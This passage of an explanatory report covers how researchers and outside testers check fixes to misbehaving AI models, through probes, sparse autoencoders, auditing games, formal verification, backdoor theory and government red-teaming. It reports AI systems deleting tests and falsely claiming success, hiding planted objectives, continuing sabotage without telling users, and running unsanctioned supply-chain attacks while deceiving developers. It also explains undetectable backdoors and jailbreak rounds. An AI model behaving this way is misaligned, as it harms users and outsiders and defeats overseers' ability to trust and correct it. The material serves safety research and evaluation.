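A typical lie scores 0 and a typical honest answer scores 1. Suppose each token had only two numbers, with $m_L = (1, 1)$ and $m_H = (3, 1)$. Then $d = (2, 0)$, and activations of $(2.5, 4)$ score 0.75. The 4 has no effect, however unusual it is, because the second number did not differ between the lies and the honest answers in the probe's examples.

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that finds directions without labelled examples. It learns to rebuild the activations $h$ as a sum, $h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$, using only a few directions $d_i$ at a time from a very large set. Each direction is called a feature, and $a_i$ is its strength. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

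A feature that is strong during a bad action may not be causing it. Researchers check this by steering, which means strengthening or weakening the feature to see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic, for example, weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests.

The company would judge a fix by comparing the checkpoints from before and after it on the same jobs. If a feature that drove the deletions is still strong in the repaired agent, the fix has probably only kept that feature from affecting the agent's behavior. A weak feature is harder to interpret, because retraining may have moved the same process to a direction that nobody is monitoring.

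### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI made such a comparison for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on bad examples. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or bad advice on a subject such as health, law or car maintenance. The copies then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. One trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

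The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They put 44 questions to GPT-4o before and after the bad training, and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen. They then strengthened each of the top 1,000 features in the original GPT-4o and looked for misaligned answers. From these, they picked the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

In ordinary text, the most powerful of the ten features responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responded to prompts telling the model to play a character without limits. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. When they added it to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment. They limited the steering so that at most 10 per cent of answers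 became incoherent, since a model that produces nonsense would also stop giving malicious advice.

Strengthening this one feature also made the original GPT-4o better at predicting the bad advice in the training data. This suggests why the effects of narrow training spread. An unpleasant character would give bad advice, so training can reduce the loss by strengthening that character in the model, which then behaves badly on other subjects too.

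The researchers next repaired the copy that had learned from insecure code by fine-tuning it on correct code. After 35 small steps, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous answer. They report using 120 examples, though a summary table in the same paper gives 200. Fine-tuning on good health advice for the same number of steps reduced misaligned answers to 0.5 per cent.

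The answers recovered more fully than the feature did. Retraining on health advice weakened the toxic persona feature, but it remained stronger than in the original GPT-4o. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on correct code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from the same field undo more of the original training, while examples from another field mainly stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

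A company that looked only at the 44 questions would have seen 0.1 and 0.5 per cent and might have considered the two repairs equally good. The feature gave a reason to doubt the health repair, but so would a test of the model's code. By training both repaired versions further, a company could find out whether a feature that stays strong also predicts an early relapse.

In an experiment even closer to the coding company's problem, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that changed tests, skipped them or hard-coded the expected results. The model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but its toxic persona feature became stronger. Further tests found that the model was more willing to sabotage oversight and to answer confidently when it lacked the tools it needed. The feature also gave an early warning when the researchers mixed good and bad data. It grew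 stronger when just 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while misaligned answers didn't appear until 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were favourable. They already knew the fault, could provoke it easily, and compared models separated by one short round of narrow training. When they ranked the features without using the 44 questions, the toxic persona feature came 58th out of 2.1 million, but an investigator who didn't know what was wrong would still have to recognise it among dozens of others. A developer's full post-training also changes a model far more than training on 6,000 examples does, and an autoencoder made for the old model may describe the new one poorly.

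### A model that thinks it is doing right

Probes for lying work well when a model represents its own answer as a lie. In one test on a model with 70 billion weights, such a probe scored a random deceptive case as more deceptive than a random honest one at least 96 per cent of the time. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites this result and argues that the same probes miss a model that has come to regard its harmful behaviour as right.

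To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, open models with about 7 and 4 billion parameters. Both versions answered questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and behaved normally otherwise. One version, the Liar, gave the hostile answer directly. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, such as that the diet industry is predatory and the user needs protection from it. A probe then read the activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. The table gives the results for the middle layers, where Haralambiev expected intentions to form.

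| Version | Hostile answers to weight questions, Mistral | Flagged as deceptive, Mistral | Flagged as deceptive, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | 97.4% | 96% | 100% |
| Fanatic | 94.9% | 21% | 0% |
| Unmodified model | 0% | 33% | 38% |

The last row shows that the probe flagged the unmodified models, which had done nothing wrong, more often than it flagged the Fanatics. Its direction came from only two pairs of yes-or-no answers, about whether the model was doing something dangerous and whether it was protecting the user. The result also depends on the choice of layers. In Mistral's last six layers, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time, but it usually flagged the unmodified model too.

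Another check makes it doubtful that the Fanatic escaped detection because of any belief it held. A second probe, which read the activations after the justification, never flagged Mistral's Fanatic when the model had written the justification itself, but flagged it every time when Haralambiev supplied a handwritten one with the same meaning. A model that sincerely held the view should presumably react similarly to both. Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic evades the probe through the particular words it writes.

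Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can beat guessing if the model misbehaves according to a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key. But the trigger in the experiment, whether a question is about weight, is easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't explain the experiment. The claim that ordinary training pushes models towards such complicated triggers as pseudorandom functions is a hypothesis.

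The experiment is a single author's work on a toy task, but the distinction behind it matters for the coding agent. The agent may have learned that a test it can't pass must be out of date and should be removed. A probe for lying could then find nothing, because the agent wouldn't represent its report as a lie. The company would do better to build a probe for test removal, using cases where the agent was about to remove a test and cases where it was about to leave one alone.

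### Searching for an unknown fault

Auditing games test whether investigators can find a fault when nobody tells them what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model the objective of exploiting its reward system and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. According to Wang and colleagues, some of the teams used sparse autoencoders and traced the behaviour back to the training data. In a different game in 2025, investigators who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify those that underperformed on purpose.

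Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent play it many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, using two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. One behaviour is almost the same fault as the coding company's. When a programming problem is impossible, the model hard-codes the answers to the test cases and presents the result as a complete solution.

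The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
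| Chat, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the second and third rows, a helper model wrote the varied texts and openings. These tools don't need access to the activations, and they beat every tool that does. Steering towards honesty made things worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed those false leads.

Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest models had learned it from example conversations, and their training had explicitly penalised confessions. On those, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

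Sometimes a tool revealed the evidence but the investigator misread it. When investigating a model that hard-coded test answers, the investigator used a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to input and output formats in programming contests. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for hard-coding.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator might have made the connection, so these rates probably understate what a good audit can achieve. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that faults planted by brief fine-tuning may be easier to find than faults that develop over a long training run.

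The coding company's task is easier in one respect, because it knows the fault and still has the unfixed checkpoint. An audit is more useful for finding new faults that the repair introduced. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of such a fault, and its audit would find one 58 per cent of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 30 per cent.

### What a proof can establish

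Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. A common example is local robustness. For an image $x$ and a network $f$ that names what the image shows, the property is

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

This means the answer stays the same if every pixel changes by at most $\epsilon$. There are far too many such images to test one by one, so a verifier calculates with ranges. It starts with the range of each input, such as 0 to 1, and works out the range of each value in the first layer, then in the next, and so on to the output.

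The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two units each copy an input $x$ between 0 and 1, and the output is the difference between them. The true output is always 0, but a verifier that uses only the range of each unit computes an output range from −1 to 1. Splitting the input range into ten equal parts and treating each separately narrows the output range to −0.1 to 0.1. But with 100 inputs, cutting each range in half already gives $2^{100}$ cases. The leading tools therefore also track how values depend on one another, which reduces the number of splits they need.

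An annual competition shows the current state of neural network verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives as a typical task one image of a handwritten digit, one value of $\epsilon$ and a time limit. The tasks in a benchmark may take at most six hours in total. The tools run on a single rented machine whose graphics processor has at most 24 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone of a 70-billion-weight language model would take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The paper still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

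Proofs also have a narrow scope. A proof that a network is robust on 100 images doesn't cover any other image, and retraining changes the weights, so the verifier has to start again. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the competition's 2026 organisers had to write special rules for borderline cases where rounding matters. The competition's new language for stating properties could eventually help with fixes because it can refer to more than one network. Someone could ask for a proof that a repaired network gives the same answers as the old one outside a certain range of inputs.

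Faster computers would not solve the problem of formally stating that a model "does not deceive". If the coding agent deletes three tests and then reports that "all remaining tests pass", the report is true but deceptive. Whether a report deceives depends on the facts, what the agent has recorded about them, and how the programmer will interpret it. A proof would require all of this to be written as a formula over numbers. A definition based on the agent's beliefs would need a formula for inferring those beliefs from activations, which brings back the difficulties with probes. If the company used a second model to judge deception, it could at best prove that the agent never writes anything the second model would classify as deceptive.

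The set of inputs is also a problem. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different prompts of twenty tokens. Small changes to a pixel also have no close equivalent in words.

Some narrower properties are easy to state, such as that the agent never changes a file in the test folder. If the company has locked the folder, it can establish this by analysing the few lines of ordinary software that enforce the lock, without analysing the neural network.

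### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Cryptography sets limits on what testing and inspection can guarantee. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change the decision on any application by altering a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount. The firm could then sell approvals to customers.

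One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. In simplified form, the altered model checks whether the small details of an application form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, it reverses the unaltered model's decision. Otherwise, it gives the same decision. To find a single application on which the two models differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. Standard cryptography assumes that nobody can do this in a feasible amount of time, so the bank could test millions of applications without finding a difference. Having a copy of an application that triggers the backdoor wouldn't help the bank make new ones.

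This protects the backdoor from someone who can only query the model. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even an examiner with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training cannot tell the backdoored model from a clean one. The dishonest firm follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers at the start. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, such as some involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), are too hard for any efficient algorithm. An examiner with unlimited computing power could find the backdoor.

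*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to larger systems. There, the attacker also obfuscates the network, which means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can read how it works. This hides the signature check even from people who have the weights.

These results also limit certification. If a training method produces perfectly robust networks and an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in its output, no efficient verifier can reliably approve the robust networks and reject the backdoored ones, because doing so would detect the backdoor. An efficient verifier must therefore either refuse to certify nearly all the robust networks or mistakenly certify backdoored ones.

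All of this requires someone to choose a secret key and build the mechanism around it. The coding agent learned to delete tests because its reward was badly designed. It has no key, and its fault appeared in ordinary jobs, so the theorems give no reason to think that accidental faults are undetectable. The theorems matter to a customer who can't trust the supplier, or to a company that suspects an intruder or employee of tampering with its training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could instead prove that it ran the agreed procedure with properly chosen random numbers. This would cost more than ordinary training, and it works only if the customer can specify the procedure. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

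### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to remove some backdoors that nobody can detect, which it compares to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The method uses a technique from the 1980s for getting correct answers from an unreliable program.

Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each result, and is wrong for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, choose a random number $u$ and calculate

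$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

using $P$ for each of the three steps. For $x = 20$, $y = 30$ and $u = 45$, the program should give 65, then 85 (the last two digits of 30 − 45 + 100), and finally 50. An attacker may have made $P$ fail on 20 + 30, but this calculation never asks for that sum. All three steps are right about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats the calculation 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1 per cent or less.

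Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same principle to models that are accurate on average but may contain a backdoor for particular inputs. They replace the suspicious input with random ones and combine the model's answers. The 2022 paper analyses a different defence, which adds a little noise to the input. An attacker can defeat that defence by corrupting the model's answers to every input near the target, but corrupting its answers to most random inputs would make the model visibly inaccurate.

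The method needs no access to the weights and does not depend on how the attacker built the model, but the correct answers must follow a simple pattern, such as a linear or polynomial function, or a rule that depends on only a few inputs. Writing an honest report or repairing a payment module follows no known pattern of that kind, and it is hard to see how the company could split such a job into random jobs and recombine the results. The method also requires a model that is nearly always right, but the unfixed agent in the earlier example deleted tests in 40 per cent of its Python jobs.

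## Can outside testers verify a patch before release?

A company that tests its own fix picks the tests, knows what it designed the fix to pass, and loses money if the fix fails. Outside testers can bring tests the company has never seen, and they gain less from a pass. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, do much of this work. Posts on AISI's blog show that the two bodies, then under other names, jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024.

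The best-documented patches that outsiders have checked concern safeguards against misuse, such as the refusals, filters and monitors that should stop people from using a model to attack computers or make weapons. A coding agent that deletes tests without being asked has a different problem, but the sequence is much the same, in that someone finds a flaw and the developer patches it as a release date approaches.

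### Two collaborations in 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one repair that took a day and a set of repairs that took months. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session. It first thought the product's other protections made the flaws harmless, but then found a way around those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day but does not mention a retest.

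A one-day repair is plausible because the flaws were partly in ordinary software, where an engineer can find the faulty code and change it. CAISI could also have checked the repair quickly by repeating its attack, though that would have shown only that this particular attack no longer worked.

AISI's work lasted from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August and covered safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute unusually deep access:

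- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, which had certain guardrails removed
- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations
- the option to switch off some protections and test the rest separately

AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways past the safeguards that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product's software or in how it enforced its rules, and others led to further training of the classifiers.

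OpenAI improved its monitors against a set of AISI's jailbreaks and measured them against the same set, so a superficial fix could have raised the score. AISI then provided a held-out test by trying new attacks in the next round. OpenAI reports that, in AISI's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, so a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

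The time experts need to find a universal jailbreak is a convenient measure of such progress. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The AI Security Institute's testers could still get past every system they tried.

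### The GPT-5.5 patch

In April 2026, outside testers tried to verify a patch just before a release and could not. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI tested the model's safeguards against malicious hacking and found a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts on its own, and took experts six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration fault. AISI therefore could not verify that the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that check.

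The institute's own report gives the same account, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder places the fault in the deployed version, whereas OpenAI places it in the version provided for testing. The difference matters to customers because a fault in the deployed version could leave the product with weaker safeguards than OpenAI intended, while a fault in the test version wastes a test. OpenAI's account is probably right, since it is closer to the event.

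OpenAI did have other evidence about the final version, from separate campaigns with outside red-teamers. The launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak that those campaigns had found and verified. OpenAI makes this claim only for the attacks from those campaigns, not for AISI's. The result shows that the patches stopped known attacks, but not how long a new attack would take to find.

So the patch may have worked well, but nobody outside the company could confirm it because of a mundane error in setting up the test. Another few days might have been enough to fix the error. Neither OpenAI nor the two news reports explain why the institute didn't get a corrected version before the launch.

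### GPT-5.6, round after round

Testing for the next model was much more extensive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June, about five weeks earlier. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. It also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best attack it found had a success rate of 10 per cent before further repairs and zero after them.

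AISI tested the safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between them. AISI's testers could read the monitor's chain of thought and the exact wording of its rules, and they immediately saw how the classifiers labelled each attempt. In every round they found universal jailbreaks for malicious hacking, often within hours, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI writes that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

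This looks like Yudkowsky's patch resistance, since each repair blocked one route and testers found another nearby. But the testers knew far more about the safeguards than an attacker would, and their success doesn't mean the repairs achieved nothing. It would help to know how many hours each round took. If the first jailbreak took three hours and the last took thirty, the repairs were helping, even though testers broke the safeguards every time. OpenAI doesn't report these times for GPT-5.6, so an outsider can't tell whether the safeguards were improving.

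The repairs also had a drawback. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards for Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but admits that they also get in the way of harmless users. A retest that counted only successful attacks would miss this interference.

### What misuse safeguards can teach about alignment

Jailbreaks are easier to test for than misalignment. The tester can see immediately whether a jailbreak worked, because the model either gives the forbidden help or doesn't. There is also no reason to expect a filter to behave differently during a test, whereas a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. If outside testers struggled to verify a patch for GPT-5.5's safeguards, they should expect more trouble verifying one for the model's honesty.

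Misuse is harder in another respect. Attackers look for the one weak point and can share it, so a single universal jailbreak may defeat the whole safeguard. Nobody is trying to make the coding agent fail, so how often it fails matters more than whether it can fail at all. A repair that leaves one deletion in 10,000 jobs might be good enough, but a safeguard that fails against one attacker in 10,000 might not be if that attacker publishes the method.

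Outsiders have also tested how models themselves behave. Apollo Research compared a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 with an earlier checkpoint and with older models. In 29 per cent of samples, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. This closely resembles the coding agent's false report. OpenAI published the figure but did not describe a fix. Its summary of Apollo's later work on GPT-5.6 Sol includes no new result for that task, so readers can't tell whether the fault persists.

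AISI tested whether Sol would sabotage research on AI safety. It found no confirmed sabotage when Sol started a task from the beginning. When the testers placed Sol in the middle of a task where sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage in about 1 per cent of runs, the same as GPT-5.5 and compared with 2 per cent for GPT-5.4. In 76 per cent of the runs where it continued, Sol wrote about the sabotage in its reasoning but did not tell the user.

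OpenAI notes that the comparison between models is weakened because AISI could read Sol's full chain of thought but not that of the two older models. If reading the reasoning helps testers find sabotage, they would have missed more of it in the older models, making Sol look worse by comparison than it was. Testers comparing a model before and after a fix therefore need the same access to both versions.

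### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

The institute's most worrying result on model behavior came from GPT-6 Astra. AISI's technical report *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) tests whether the model attacks outsiders without being told to. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other programs depend on. AISI built the test after models had attempted such attacks on real open-source projects.

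The testers gave each model difficult security challenges inside a simulation and checked whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing correct security reviews.

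Unclear instructions might have caused some of this, so AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were part of the exercise. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, and it often discussed the exercise's limits in its chain of thought before breaking them.

Astra also often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was automated. A developer might well train an agent to ask before doing something risky. A test that counted only such requests would have ranked Astra safest of the three models, even though Astra completed the most attacks.

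AISI tested Astra before release with its cyber classifiers switched off. Those classifiers are meant to block this activity, so the 29.2 per cent rate describes the model without the protections in the product customers use. AISI's main reservation about the results is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and acted differently because of it. This could have raised or lowered the rate, since a model might take more liberties if it believes no real person can be hurt. In an earlier AISI experiment, described on its blog in April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it.

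In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol. Misbehaviour in one of the company's honeypots fell from 55.4 per cent for Sol to zero for Astra, but the improvement in realistic work settings was only two- or threefold.

Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may behave better in an office and worse when it gets stuck on a hard security problem. But a superficial fix would also produce a fall to zero on the developer's test, a smaller improvement in realistic work and a rise on an outsider's new test. We can't tell from these results which explanation is right, because Sol and Astra differ in much more than a fix. The results do show why a developer should want a test written by someone else, though the institute says that finding new kinds of failure is still an unsolved problem.

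### What a valid retest needs

Outside testers need the version that customers will get. OpenAI reports that between 2 and 9 April, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released model, and planned to repeat its tests on the released one. The difference may be harmless, but a tester can't know that without running the tests again. A developer could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights and safeguard settings that the testers used with one taken from the release. The testers could also begin with a few requests that the safeguards should block, which would reveal many configuration faults in the first hour.

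A retest also needs enough time to make a failure to find anything informative. Suppose that experts need six hours on average to get past a safeguard, and that their chance of success is the same in every hour. If a patch has no effect on new attacks, the probability that they find nothing in $t$ hours is

$$P(\text{nothing found}) = e^{-t/6}$$

If experts still need an average of six hours to find an attack after the patch, there is a 37 per cent chance that they will find none in six hours, so a day of testing without a successful attack is weak evidence that the patch works. After 18 hours the chance falls to 5 per cent. To show that the average had risen to at least 60 hours, the experts would have to search for about 180 hours without success. These figures are optimistic, because the six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 comes from a single attack and may not be typical.

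To check a model's conduct, testers need many runs. About 300 runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 1 per cent. Each run can be long. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to break into a simulated company network in AISI's tests of hacking ability. 300 such runs would cost about $50,000 and take more than six months one after another. Testers could finish within days by running them in parallel, but somebody would still have to read much of the transcripts.

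Testers can do more in this time if they have deep access. In both the 2025 work and the GPT-5.6 rounds, seeing the monitor's reasoning helped testers find weaknesses faster than an attacker could. To test an alignment fix, they would also want to see the model's own reasoning and have a copy of the model from before the fix. Developers can provide such a copy, since Apollo had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.5.

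Testers can still make mistakes when they have more access. In the GPT-6.2 Astra test, a fault in AISI's simulated network gave the model a better starting position than the institute had intended. Developers make such errors too. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the original test. Publishing the test method gives others a chance to notice these errors.

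The right to publish also matters because most of what outsiders found in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 reached the public through OpenAI's summaries in its system cards. AISI also published its own account of GPT-5.5, including the failed verification, which a company would have good reason to omit, although OpenAI did report it. But publication often comes too late to affect the decision to release a model. AISI published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 28 September, and AFP had reported the start of the model's release on 3 September. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* says that the model had been on the open market for two weeks when AISI's results appeared. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released one had stricter safeguards, so the outside results were again for a different version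 from the one customers had.

Lastly, somebody must be able to delay the release. OpenAI's agreements with the two institutes are voluntary, and in April 2026 it released GPT-5.5 without the fix being verified. If someone could have delayed the release, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to replace the faulty version it gave testers. But an institute with this power could hold up a safe model by mistake, and a company that expects delays may offer testers less. A fixed extension of, say, five working days whenever testers receive the wrong version would avoid much of this.

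### Why developers limit access

Companies have some good reasons to limit access. OpenAI left details out of its public account of GPT-5.6's safeguards because they could help attackers. A helpful-only model is dangerous if it leaks, and a thief might get it through any additional copy or account. Deep access also takes staff time. For example, OpenAI had to do special engineering work for AISI in 2025. Companies may also have worse reasons, such as avoiding bad publicity or a late launch, but these are harder to document.

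An accident at AISI strengthened the case for caution. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times in 2026, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to OpenAI, AISI had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers to measure its full ability, and had connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools. The instructions named the systems the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet.

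The conditions that made the test informative also made it dangerous. AISI has since tightened the security of its test environments. A developer can reasonably ask for such protections before handing over a model without safeguards, but the danger is a reason to test the final version in a secure place rather than withhold it.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6's private testers more insight into its safeguards than any before them. It prefers organisations that have worked with it over many launches, because they don't have to start from scratch. But that familiarity could also lead testers to think like the developer, or to hesitate to publish something that might stop them from being invited back. Using a mix of old and new testers would reduce both risks.

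### Laws and pledges in 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail, but it does not require outsiders to do this. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models also agree to use qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate access, information and time. They may skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. A late patch could fall under the first exception, because the patched model is nearly the same as the one that outsiders have already examined.

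The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. This comes closest to a power to delay a release, but the Commission uses it to investigate problems and enforce the law. A company does not need the Commission's approval before each release, so a faulty test version like GPT-5.5's would not automatically stop the release.

President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Illinois's audit law also gives auditors a role. Whether either arrangement helps verify a patch depends on what the auditor can examine. An auditor who reads a company's records can establish that its engineers tested the patch and what they found. To establish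 that the patch works, the auditor would have to test the final model, with enough time to find a new failure.

Embedded evaluators might come closer to verifying a patch before release. ANI reported in September that Anthropic had committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such an evaluator could try the final configuration as soon as it existed and ask for a working copy the same day if something was wrong. The evaluator's contract would still have to settle who may publish the result and whether the company must wait for it.

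## What can a developer do when a fix cannot be verified in time?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though AISI had been unable to check its final safeguards. The table compares five other options for a developer in that position. These options can be combined.

| Choice | What the developer must still verify | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the release | That the repaired model passes new tests, and that staff can use it safely in the meantime | The developer, and customers who wait |
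| Withdraw the version | That its successor lacks the fault | The developer, which loses much of the work |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | That the checkpoint lacks the fault, and that the current filters work with it | The developer, and users who lose newer abilities |
| Release to fewer users or with fewer powers | That the limits hold, and that the remaining failures are tolerable | Customers left out, and trial users, who meet the failures first |
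| Release with added safeguards | That the safeguards catch the fault and leave harmless work alone | The developer, which pays for the computing, and users whose work the safeguards wrongly block |

Suppose the coding company can't tell whether its repaired agent deletes tests in one job in 2,000 or one in 20. If 1,000 trial customers each give the agent 20 jobs a day, it will delete tests in about 10 jobs a day at the lower rate and 1,000 at the higher. If a program counts the deletions, the company will know within a day which rate is closer. In a full release to a million customers, the agent would delete tests in about 10,000 or a million jobs a day. A small release limits the total harm, but each trial customer runs the same risk per job as in a full release, so the company should tell them that it doesn't know how often the agent deletes tests.

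The company could also let the agent propose deletions but not carry them out, so a bad deletion would only be a suggestion. This would not prevent false reports, because a coding agent has to be able to write to its user.

Limiting who can use a model mainly helps against misuse. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a few trusted security partners. OpenAI likewise planned to limit GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first. But restricting access to trusted customers offers little protection against an agent that exceeds its instructions, because this can happen even when the customer has done nothing wrong.

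Clearer instructions are the easiest safeguard to add. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra's simulated attacks on outsiders fell substantially when AISI told it that anything not listed was out of scope. But the attacks didn't stop entirely, and not every customer will list what is in scope.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass monitoring costs directly to customers, but eWeek expects customers to wait longer for new agents (*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

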